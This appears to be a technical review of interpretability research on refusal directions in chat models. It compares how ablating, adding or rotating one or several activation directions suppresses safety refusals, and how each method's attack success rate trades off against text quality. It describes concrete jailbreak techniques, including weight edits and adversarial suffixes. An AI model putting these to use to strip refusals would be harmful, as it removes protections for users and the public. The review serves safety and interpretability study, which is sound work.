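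The study paired 200 harmful requests with harmless ones and subtracted the hidden states of each pair to find directions for safety refusals. It then extracted one, two, three or five directions from these differences in three ways. Clustering averages the differences within each cluster, so a single cluster gives the usual difference-in-means vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the differences' squared length. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference.

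In both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, one direction gave nearly all the achievable control over safety refusals, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. Clustering, SVD and PCA all worked for extracting directions in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. It may have failed because the average difference that it subtracts is the standard refusal vector. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to make the text incoherent, which lowered the score.

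These tests measure how many directions are enough to control refusal, which may be fewer than the model uses. If ablating one direction stops nearly all refusals, ablating more can't raise the score much, even if the other directions also affect refusal. The addition test is even weaker evidence about rank, because α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k is itself a single vector. Adding five directions at fixed strengths is therefore still a rank-1 edit. A larger k only gives the experimenter more vectors to choose from, so an improvement would mean the first vector wasn't the best one available.

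The results were very different for models told to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Wang and colleagues built directions for this general refusal by comparing refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. In Llama, adding more than three directions gave little extra control, but ablating up to five directions failed in every test setting. In Qwen, ablation changed some refusals but badly damaged the text. The directions for safety refusals also had little effect on general refusals.

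Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry, but they may have extracted the wrong directions. They took the hidden states after a complete answer, when the model may represent that the answer was a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. A model told to refuse everything may also rely on its general ability to follow instructions, which comparing refusals with helpful answers would not isolate. These five directions failed, but a different five, or even one, might work.

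### Cones of interchangeable directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead of difference-in-means to find refusal directions. They trained each direction to meet three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The trained directions jailbroke models about as well as the standard difference-in-means ones. In Qwen2.5 14B, ablation gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.7 per cent with the trained direction and 76.2 per cent with the standard one. The trained directions did less damage to performance on TruthfulQA, where the drop was 40 per cent smaller on average.

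They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with orthonormal basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every vector

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

A cone excludes negative coefficients because reversing a direction could reverse its effect on refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, though in larger Qwen2.5 models they remained effective in higher-dimensional cones.

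A five-dimensional cone therefore offers many alternative rank-1 edits. It doesn't require an attacker to remove five directions, so it is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that removing one is enough.

It is less clear whether the alternative directions act on separate mechanisms. Suppose a toy model has three-dimensional activations, where refusal depends only on the first entry and the second holds a large constant. A harmful request produces the activation (12, 41, 0). The directions (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, −5), before scaling to length 1, are at right angles because 9 + 16 − 25 = 0. Ablating the first subtracts 4 × (3, 4, 5) and leaves (0, 25, −20), while ablating the second leaves (0, 25, 20). Each edit removes all of the refusal signal, although the signal occupies a single dimension.

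This happens because both directions overlap with the constant, which makes the subtraction larger than it would be with the refusal signal alone. Real hidden states also contain large constants, including the massive activations. Finding several perpendicular directions that each suppress refusal is therefore not enough to show that refusal has several mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues also doubt that perpendicular directions are necessarily independent. They found that ablating one refusal direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions satisfy if ablating either one does not change the cosine between the hidden state and the other at any layer considered.

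Several directions approximately met this condition, and each suppressed refusal significantly better than a random vector, though those found later had a lower ASR. In Gemma 2 2B, the ASR rose with each direction added to a joint ablation, and ablating four together gave a higher ASR than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

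Wollschläger and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. The gains could also come from several directions each partly suppressing the same mechanism. In the toy model, ablating both directions leaves (−12, 9, 0), which is further from refusal than ablating either one alone. This explanation is more plausible because every direction was trained to produce the same target answers, which the model had generated with its difference-in-means direction ablated. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

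A prompt can also influence at least one of the independent directions. The researchers trained meaningless suffixes both to suppress that direction and to make the model begin with a compliant phrase. The suffixes succeeded on 36 per cent of harmful requests, about the same rate as ablating the direction. Because the training also rewarded compliance directly, this result doesn't show that suppressing the direction caused the successes.

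### Five directions in the Qwen 3 models

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, looked for a cheaper way to find several directions at once. The method trains a nonlinear classifier f to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their hidden states. At each hidden state h_i, the gradient ∇f gives the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients from all n examples into one matrix:

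M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive on average. A linear classifier would give only one such direction, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The recursive feature machine (RFM) feeds M back into the classifier's measure of distance, retrains the classifier and repeats. This takes seconds on a laptop, while optimising a cone takes hours.

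Winninger then edited the models' weights to reduce their output along these directions. The edit removes the leading direction completely, but removes only a fraction μ_i/μ₁ of direction i, where μ_i is its eigenvalue. An edit with five directions is therefore weaker than removing all five completely (h − UUᵀh). The table gives the ASR in per cent. The "clusters" method computes a difference-in-means vector for each topic of harmful request and keeps the vectors that overlap least.

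| Model | No edit | Difference-in-means, 1 | RFM, 1 | RFM, 3 | RFM, 5 | Clusters, 5 | Cone, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 | 74 | 72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 | 91 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 | 12 | not run |

Five directions always gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than one. Winninger describes the ASR as rising monotonically with the number of directions, though in two models it dips slightly at three, within the stated error. In Qwen3 8B, one direction left the great majority of refusals intact, and three raised the ASR above 50 per cent. In Qwen3 14B, five directions raised it to only 19 per cent. The 14B model also lost accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU, which Winninger could not explain, so the edit may be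 faulty there.

The number of directions needed evidently depends on the method used to find them. With five directions in Qwen3 8B, RFM achieved about twice the attack success rate of the other two methods. Cone optimisation may gain little from extra directions because it rewards each one for suppressing refusal on its own, which favours directions that duplicate one another.

The additional RFM directions also don't fully behave like refusal directions. When Winninger steered Qwen3 8B towards refusing harmless requests, the leading direction worked. The second produced some refusals but soon turned the text into nonsense, and the others had no meaningful effect. Ablation was also much less effective when it left out the leading direction. The extra directions may carry information about a request's topic or language, since the training requests were in English, French, Chinese and Japanese.

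### Random subspaces of equal rank

Editing more directions changes more of the hidden state, so a rise in ASR with rank could be due to general disturbance. Winninger tested this by ablating one, three and five random directions. In Qwen3 1.7B, the ASR rose from 22 to 45 per cent. The other models did not become more compliant, and the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B did not change with up to ten random directions.

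The control makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the result in Qwen3 8B, but leaves that explanation open for the smallest model. The control is also fairly easy to pass, because a random rank-5 subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only 0.12 per cent of a hidden state's squared length, while directions learned from the model's activations may contain far more.

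A better control would keep the leading refusal direction and replace only the other four. The replacements could be directions along which activations vary strongly over harmless text, chosen so that the edit changes the hidden state by the same amount as the original edit. If the ASR still rose from 20 to 73 per cent in Qwen3 8B, the original four directions would have no special connection to refusal.

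Wang and colleagues report no results for random subspaces, though their coherence check prevents broken text from counting as a success. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their independent directions with random vectors, which is a fair control for ablating one direction at a time. They also found that the attack success rate rose when they ablated several directions together. That result should be compared with ablating a random subspace of the same rank, but the baseline they plot is the difference-in-means direction.

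### Refusal in the chain of thought

Reasoning models complicate the question because they write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how the chain of thought affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without steering. They computed one difference-in-means direction at the end of the request and another at the end of the thinking, then subtracted a multiple of one of them from the hidden states.

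| Steering direction | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| From the end of the thinking | Original | 43% |
| From the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| From the end of the request | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the model kept its original chain of thought. The model had written that text without steering, often including ethical reasons for declining, which it reads again as it writes the answer. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, compliance rose to 94 per cent. The new text still produced 48 per cent compliance after the researchers turned steering off.

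Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought encode refusal jointly. But the chain of thought affects the answer only through the hidden states the model computes from it, so it is better understood as renewing the refusal signal than as storing refusal separately. A single direction was enough for 94 per cent compliance as long as steering also applied while the model was thinking, so the experiment doesn't suggest that refusal needs more than one direction.

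The 70 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as evidence that the original chain of thought works against steering. But the 0 per cent baseline comes from runs with that chain of thought, and a reasoning model that has to answer without thinking may refuse less often even without steering. Measuring how often the model complies without either steering or a chain of thought would show how much of the 70 per cent is due to steering. All of the results come from one model.

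### Do one direction and five directions conflict?

The two studies that reach opposite conclusions about rank tested different models and counted success differently.

| | Wang and colleagues | Winninger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 1.7B to 14B |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes, in Qwen3 |
| Directions from | Clustering, SVD, PCA | Gradients of a classifier |
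| Extra directions | Fully removed | Partly removed |
| Judge | Qwen3.8-27B | Mistral NeMo and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A success is | Coherent and not a refusal | Agreement plus harmful information |

The conflict is mild for models that answer directly. In Qwen2.5 7B, one RFM direction scored 77 per cent and five scored 96. Wang and colleagues would count a polite, coherent but useless answer as a success, while Winninger would count it as a failure. Their score can therefore reach its ceiling with one direction while Winninger's can still rise. Winninger's two judges agreed on only 84 per cent of answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. The training data also came partly from HarmBench, the source of the test requests, so some requests may have appeared in both.

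A more serious discrepancy is that one direction fails in Qwen3 8B and 14B. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. Size can't fully explain the failure, because ablating one difference-in-means direction gave an ASR of 76 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B and 79 per cent in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues edited. Reasoning can't fully explain it either, because Yang and colleagues achieved 94 per cent with one direction.

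Results for Qwen3 8B conflict. Cheng and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 88.8 per cent after adding a single difference-in-means vector, whereas Winninger measured 7 per cent after ablating one. The two studies used different judges and test requests, and may have differed in thinking mode, but a different judge is unlikely to explain a gap of about 80 points.

The type of edit could account for much of it, since ablation sets a component to zero, and zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the component averages 2 for harmful requests and −10 for harmless ones. Ablation then moves a harmful request only 2 of the 12 units towards the harmless average, while addition can move it all 12. In such a model, ablating one direction would fail even if refusal depended on that direction alone.

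The choice of layer is another possible cause. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by testing its effect on refusal, whereas Winninger chose layers by how accurately the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests. A direction that separates the requests well may have little effect on the model's answer. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate could both induce refusal and keep side effects low, so it is easy to choose a poor one.

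One experiment could separate these explanations by ablating and adding the same difference-in-means vector in Qwen3 8B, with thinking on and off, and scoring every answer with the same judge. If addition worked with thinking on and ablation did not, the low ASR would be a limitation of ablation and would be little evidence about the number of directions. For now, the evidence that large reasoning models need several directions is suggestive but weak.

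### Control without a separate store of safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue against the idea that a direction that controls refusal is where a model keeps its safety training. Their main experiments concern a model's weights, not its activations. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Several proposed defences rely on such a subspace to preserve safety during further training.

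The subspace matters for useful training as well as harmful training, which suggests that it is not specific to safety. The researchers trained models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each change that lay in the subspace. For comparison, they used random subspaces of equal rank, made from either randomly chosen directions of the same difference or a random matrix. For both kinds of training, the leading directions preserved more of the effect than the random ones. When models learned from a mixture of the two, removing the leading directions reduced mathematical skill and harmfulness together.

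Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are generally influential and have no special connection to safety. Their figures for Llama 2 7B fit this conclusion less well. When half of the directions were kept, the leading ones preserved 52 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, while randomly chosen directions from the same difference preserved 21 per cent. For mathematics, the figures were about 60 and 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because the accuracies are rounded, but the subspace seems to matter more for harmfulness than for mathematics in this model.

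They also compared the subspaces that held most of the squared length of each model's hidden states on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. If harmful prompts shared a region of their own, the subspaces for the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the one for mathematics, but this was not always the case. However, this test could easily miss a refusal direction, because a direction can control refusal while holding very little of the hidden states' squared length.

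Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works and think it shows that refusal is highly sensitive to certain directions in a given model at certain layers. A distinct safety subspace would also have to encode only safety and persist through further training. The single-direction experiments don't fully test either condition, or establish whether the direction represents harm in general. One could test persistence by extracting a refusal direction, training the model on an unrelated task, and checking whether the old direction still controls refusal as effectively as a newly extracted one.

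## What does stronger steering gain, and what does it cost in text quality?

Stronger steering suppresses more refusals up to a point. Beyond that it gains little, and the text starts to become incoherent. The attack success rate (ASR) then falls if the judge requires harmful content, but it can keep rising if the judge only checks for refusal phrases. The loss of quality depends on both the direction and the distance an edit moves the hidden state, so the same steering strength α can do little damage with one method and ruin the text with another.

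### Three ranges of steering strength

Let L be the logit of an answering token minus the logit of a refusing one, and suppose that L is −6 for a harmful request before steering. Suppose also that each unit of α raises L by 2 and that the model chooses only between these two tokens, so it picks the answering one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The last column assumes that damage to the text grows with the square of α.

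| α | L | Chance of answering | Damage (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 36 |

The first unit of steering is too weak to change the answer, and the next three produce most of the increase in the chance of answering. Going from 5 to 6 units adds less than 2 percentage points to that chance but damages the text more than the first three units combined. In a real model, the output eventually breaks down as steering gets stronger, and the chance of a usable answer starts to fall.

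The model refuses some requests more firmly than others, and the same vector also affects requests differently. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied behaviours other than jailbreaking and traced much of this variation to the training examples. A vector works more reliably when the activation differences it averages point in similar directions. Because requests vary, one value of α can be too weak for some and strong enough to ruin the text for others, so the average curve is smoother and peaks lower than it would with a separate α for each request.

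The assumption about damage comes from a theoretical result. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Steering adds αM_t to the logit of each token t. M_t measures how much more likely the token is in texts that express the target concept than in texts that don't. The probability p_t of the token then changes at the rate

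dp_t/dα = p_t (M_t − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, this average rises. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it.

Suppose only three words are possible, with M values of 0, 2 and 3 and initial probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. At α = 2, the probabilities are 9, 50 and 41 per cent, so the model uses both words that fit the concept. At α = 6, the third word's probability is 98 per cent, and if this happens at every step, the model writes the same word over and over.

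For small α, the model's average loss on ordinary text rises by

½ × (average variance of M) × α².

There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. At very large α the loss stops rising, because real models rescale the hidden state before passing it to each component. When αv is much longer than h, the rescaled sum is practically v alone, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and stronger steering can't make it any worse.

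Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these patterns in 11 language models, measuring the loss on a million tokens of web text. The concept usually became more common along an S-shaped curve as α rose, but in some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token instead and the output degenerated. They tested 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and sycophancy, but not refusal. The claim that steering always raises the loss is strictly true only for a perfectly trained model. A chat model has been trained further since it learned to predict web text, so its loss on such text is probably not at the minimum, and a small edit could lower it slightly.

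Steering a model towards refusal produces the same rise and fall. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it raised Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on unsafe requests to between 90 and 95 per cent at the best strengths, depending on the dataset. At higher strengths, the rate fell to nearly zero. The vector still pointed towards refusal, so most likely the model could no longer write a refusal. A low refusal rate at high strength therefore does not prove that a model has become compliant, whether it is steered towards refusal or away from it.

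### How the judge changes the curve

Suppose a researcher steers a model at three strengths and collects 100 answers to harmful requests at each. These invented figures show how two judges would score the answers.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with a stock phrase | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Readable harmful answers | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Polite answers with no harmful content | 5 | 10 | 5 |
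| Gibberish | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| **ASR from a list of refusal phrases** | **20%** | **85%** | **95%** |
| **ASR from a judge of harmful content** | **15%** | **70%** | **30%** |

The phrase list counts every answer except a stock refusal as a success, so its ASR is highest when most answers are gibberish. The ASR from the content judge, which counts only readable harmful answers, falls by more than half between medium and strong steering. Choosing the steering strength by the phrase list's ASR would therefore select the setting with the fewest usable answers per reported success.

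*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) scored a refusal-suppressing vector in Gemma 2 2B at four strengths, using both HarmBench's classifier and a phrase-based measure on the same 22 requests.

| Strength | HarmBench classifier | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 23% | 64% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 91% |
| Highest | 41% | 77% |

The phrase-based rate was much higher throughout, and on its own would suggest that the vector nearly always worked. Gibberish probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because it should have widened the gap as steering grew stronger, yet the two measures differed by 9 answers at the lowest strength and 8 at the highest. Most of the disputed answers may have been evasive or harmless. The samples are also tiny, so the fall in the HarmBench rate at the highest strength amounts to two answers.

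Broken text can also make a phrase list miscount in the other direction. Vu and Nguyen (2025) found in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3.2 3B produced incoherent text containing scattered refusal phrases in several languages. Qwen2.5 3B mostly mixed in Chinese refusal phrases, although the prompts were in English. A list of English phrases would count some of this text as refusal and some as success, for reasons that have little to do with whether steering suppressed refusal.

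One remedy is to screen out broken answers before counting. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which steers models towards refusal as a defence, treats an answer as degenerate if a single token makes up more than 40 per cent of it, or if the number of distinct tokens is less than 0.3 times the total. These tests take little compute and catch endless repetition, but they would miss fluent nonsense. The second test also depends on length, because even a good answer repeats more of its words as it gets longer.

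Judge models that read the whole answer can handle these cases better, but they also make mistakes. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) steer a model's output scores instead of its activations. They checked three candidate judges against 100 human labels before choosing one, and found that average coherence fell from 3.74 to 2.14 out of 5 under their strongest steering. In the first stage of their search for important components, Siu and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the hidden states along the refusal direction. They avoided ASR at this stage partly because incoherent output can inflate it.

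### Movement that serves no purpose

To first order, moving the activations at right angles to the gradient of L does nothing to suppress refusal. But later layers still process that movement, and it can change the model's word probabilities in ways unrelated to the request.

The usual way to measure such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small edit δ, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after is approximately

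½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

J describes how the last layer's hidden state responds to a change at the steered layer. H, the Fisher information, describes how the predicted probabilities respond to a change in that hidden state. Together they determine how much the predicted probabilities change when the steered layer's activations move in a given direction. If every direction had an equal effect, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the size of the change would depend only on the edit's length.

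In a toy model with three dimensions, the gradient of L is (1, 1, 0) and an edit δ has a penalty of ½(δ₁² + 9δ₂² + 4δ₃²). All five edits below raise L by 10.

| Edit | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, (5, 5, 5) | 8.7 | 175 |
| Third entry removed, (5, 5, 0) | 7.1 | 125 |
| Second dimension only, (0, 10, 0) | 10 | 450 |
| First dimension only, (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 50 |
| Cheapest edit, (9, 1, 0) | 9.1 | 45 |

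Removing the third entry reduces the damage by 50 units without weakening the effect, because movement in that dimension did not contribute to L. The least damaging edit is longer than the whole vector but does about a quarter of the damage. Keeping only the first dimension is almost as good, while keeping only the second is by far the worst choice. Whether masking improves text quality therefore depends on how much damage movement in the kept dimensions does, which neither the size of a vector's entries nor the size of the activations directly measures.

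*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a steering method. If q is the gradient of the quantity to be changed, the smallest edit, as measured by G, that achieves a given change points along G⁻¹q, with a small correction to keep the inverse stable. In the toy model, this gives the edit (9, 1, 0). Because G changes as the hidden state moves, the method takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each.

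They tested it on verb forms, for example by steering a model from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". To compare the methods cleanly, they steered with each one until the target form had a set share of the probability, from 30 to 90 per cent, and then measured how much the probabilities of all unrelated words had changed relative to one another. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's disturbance to FishBack's. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

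| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Vector from one pair of prompts | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| FishBack without the Fisher correction | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The third row best measures what the geometry adds, since the two versions differ only in whether they use G. The 6.5 for GPT-2 Small is mostly due to the poor quality of a vector made from a single pair of prompts. Results also varied widely around the medians. In GPT-2 Small, the difference-in-means vector did less damage than FishBack in about 31 per cent of cases. At the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models, the advantage of the Fisher correction was no longer statistically significant.

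These results support the general claim that edits with the same effect can differ a good deal in their side effects. They don't show how much one could reduce the damage from suppressing refusal. A verb form is a choice between two known words at a single position, whereas a jailbreak has to keep the model complying through a whole answer, and no list of word pairs defines compliance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also counted a case only if both methods reached the target, which leaves out cases where a method failed completely.

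### Damage to general abilities

Siu and colleagues measured the side effects of suppressing refusal itself. They compared two versions of directional ablation, one dense and one sparse. The dense edit removes the refusal direction from the output of every component before the chosen layer. The sparse edit acts only on selected components and uses about half of the dimensions. The table gives each model's original score and the change after each edit. MMLU and GSM8K scores are in percentage points, and perplexity is measured on the Pile.

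| Model | MMLU | Dense | Sparse | GSM8K | Dense | Sparse | Perplexity | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 46.3 | −1.6 | −3.0 | 10.83 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.4 | −22.4 | −2.0 | 86.7 | −28.1 | −1.4 | 9.64 | +2.59 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 89.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 10.50 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 83.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 95.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 6.06 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

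The dense edit removed nearly half of Phi-4-mini's margin over guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent because each question has four options. The sparse edit avoided almost all of this loss. In the other three models, both edits lowered scores by at most 3 points.

The sparse edit did no more damage than the dense one in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions are both small and both on GSM8K. For Gemma, the edits differ by 1.4 points, about one standard error for a single score if the test used all 1,319 questions. Most of the sparse edit's advantages are just as small, so the one large difference is more informative than the count of ten out of twelve.

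Siu and colleagues suggest that Phi-4-mini's refusal direction is entangled with its general abilities and that the sparse edit isolates the part specific to refusal. The result fits this explanation, but the sparse edit restricted both the components and the dimensions, so it doesn't show which restriction helped. Restricting the components seems the more likely cause, because the dimension mask barely changes the vector's direction and probably wouldn't have saved 20 points by itself.

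The two edits may also differ in how well they suppress refusal. In Phi-4-mini, the sparse edit achieved 93 per cent of the ASR of a standard ablation applied at a single point in the model. But the dense edit in the ability tests acts on every component separately, and the comparison doesn't include its ASR. If the dense edit suppressed more refusals than the sparse one, some of its extra damage would come from that stronger effect. This is not a convincing explanation on its own for a gap of more than 20 points on two tests, but it could easily explain the smaller gaps in the other models.

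### Rotation and the perplexity of steered text

In activation addition, the length of an edit grows with α without limit. Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, limits it by rotating the hidden state instead. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction and rotate the part of the hidden state in that plane to a chosen angle. If the plane spans the first two dimensions, the part of the toy hidden state (5, 2, 1, 3) in the plane is (5, 2), which has length 5.4. Rotating this part to point in the negative direction of the first dimension gives (−5.4, 0, 1, 3). The length of the whole state is unchanged, and no rotation in this plane can move the state by more than 10.8, twice the length of the part being rotated.

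Six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters changed from refusal to compliance and back as the steering angle went through a full circle. The models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle. The two 3B models often didn't, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that share the plane in smaller models. An adaptive version that rotates only hidden states with a positive component along the refusal direction largely solved the problem. This fits the geometric account, since the adaptive version doesn't change states that have no refusal to remove.

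Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Long random vectors can break refusal, but a random rotation is a much smaller edit. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the part of a hidden state that lies in a random plane is typically only 2 or 3 per cent as long as the whole state, so rotating that part barely changes the state.

Vu and Nguyen assessed the text by its perplexity, which measures how well the unsteered model predicts it. For Qwen2.5 3B, the ordinary rotation raised perplexity well above the normal level over more than half of the circle, which matches the incoherent output. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity stayed closer to normal even though the text was often incoherent, so perplexity evidently does not always detect incoherence.

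Low perplexity doesn't always mean good text, either. With the adaptive version, steered answers had lower perplexity than unsteered ones at the angles where the models complied. Vu and Nguyen infer that harmful answers are still more probable than refusals under the unsteered model, and that safety training hides harmful behaviour without removing it. The drop could also have simpler explanations. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a long answer in a standard format can score better than a short refusal because most of its words are easy to predict. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, because a model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. Comparing compliant answers with other compliant answers of similar length would avoid much of this problem.

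The models' scores on short benchmark tests mostly stayed close to normal. The exception was again Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores dropped over part of the circle. Each test has only about 100 questions, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

### Comparing methods at equal quality

Steering strength has no common unit, because the length of an edit depends on the vector, the mask and α, while a rotation is measured by its angle. Even with a single method, a strength that suits one model may not suit another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the strength that defended Falcon-Mamba was too high for the related Falcon3-Mamba, which became more compliant and produced degenerate text. The study therefore sets the strength separately for each model.

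Comparing two methods at the same α can reverse their ranking. Suppose that at α = 2, method A has an ASR of 60 per cent and a text quality of 4.0 out of 5, while method B has an ASR of 80 per cent and a text quality of 3.0. Method B looks like the stronger attack at this α, but if method A reaches 85 per cent with a quality of 3.2 at α = 3, it beats B's result on both measures.

The solution is to hold one of the two outcomes constant. We can fix the intended effect and compare the side effects, as FishBack's tests did, or fix an acceptable level of damage and compare the effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend the second approach for choosing the steering strength α. They suggest first finding the highest α at which the text doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

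Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, applied this kind of rule to jailbreaking. Their method, KAS, replaces the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the current hidden state. Each of 128 stored states from harmless requests attracts the hidden state h, and each of 128 from harmful requests repels it, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

k(h, y) = exp(−‖h − y‖²/2σ²).

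Here y is a stored state, and σ determines how quickly its influence fades. If the harmless states form two separate groups, a difference-in-means vector moves every hidden state towards the empty space between the groups, while KAS moves each hidden state towards the nearer group.

For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest ASR on 39 harmful requests without raising perplexity on harmless examples by more than 5 per cent. They then tested these settings on 100 other harmful requests and a new set of harmless examples, with LlamaGuard 3 as the judge. Curveball and CHaRS are other methods that adapt the edit to the hidden state. Each cell gives the ASR, then the perplexity.

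| Model | Difference-in-means | KAS | CHaRS | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% / 6.70 | 96% / 6.60 | 92% / 7.89 | 2% / 8.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% / 10.17 | 86% / 10.03 | 77% / 10.16 | 0% / 10.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% / 6.43 | 94% / 6.81 | 95% / 8.19 | 0% / 5.61 |

Curveball reached a high ASR in Qwen and Gemma only at strengths that exceeded the perplexity limit, so a comparison of peak ASRs alone would have made it look far better. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that Curveball may have been at a disadvantage because it used 256 stored states in this comparison, while the original work used 1,500 to 2,000.

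KAS has the best results in Qwen and Gemma, though its leads over the difference-in-means vector are only 1.4 and 1.8 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. In Llama, the two methods have the same ASR but KAS has a higher perplexity, so the simpler difference-in-means vector is slightly better.

The perplexities suggest that the methods weren't compared at equal text quality. In Llama they range from 5.61 to 8.19, a difference of 46 per cent, although every chosen setting had met the 5 per cent limit on the first set of examples. Either some edits make the model better than usual at predicting this text, or the limit didn't carry over to the new examples. A fairer test would adjust each method's strength until the perplexities matched on the test examples too, or report the whole curve of ASR against perplexity. Reporting the curve is more informative if two methods' curves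 cross, because the better method then depends on how much damage to the text is acceptable.

Similar perplexity doesn't guarantee similar quality in other respects. All four methods had almost the same perplexity in Gemma, but scores on a short version of TruthfulQA were 54 per cent with the difference-in-means vector, 44 per cent with KAS and 61 per cent with Curveball. With about 100 questions, a 10-point difference is 1.4 standard errors, but Curveball's 17-point lead over KAS is less likely to be due to chance. Curveball left refusal intact, so KAS's lower score may be a side effect of suppressing refusal.

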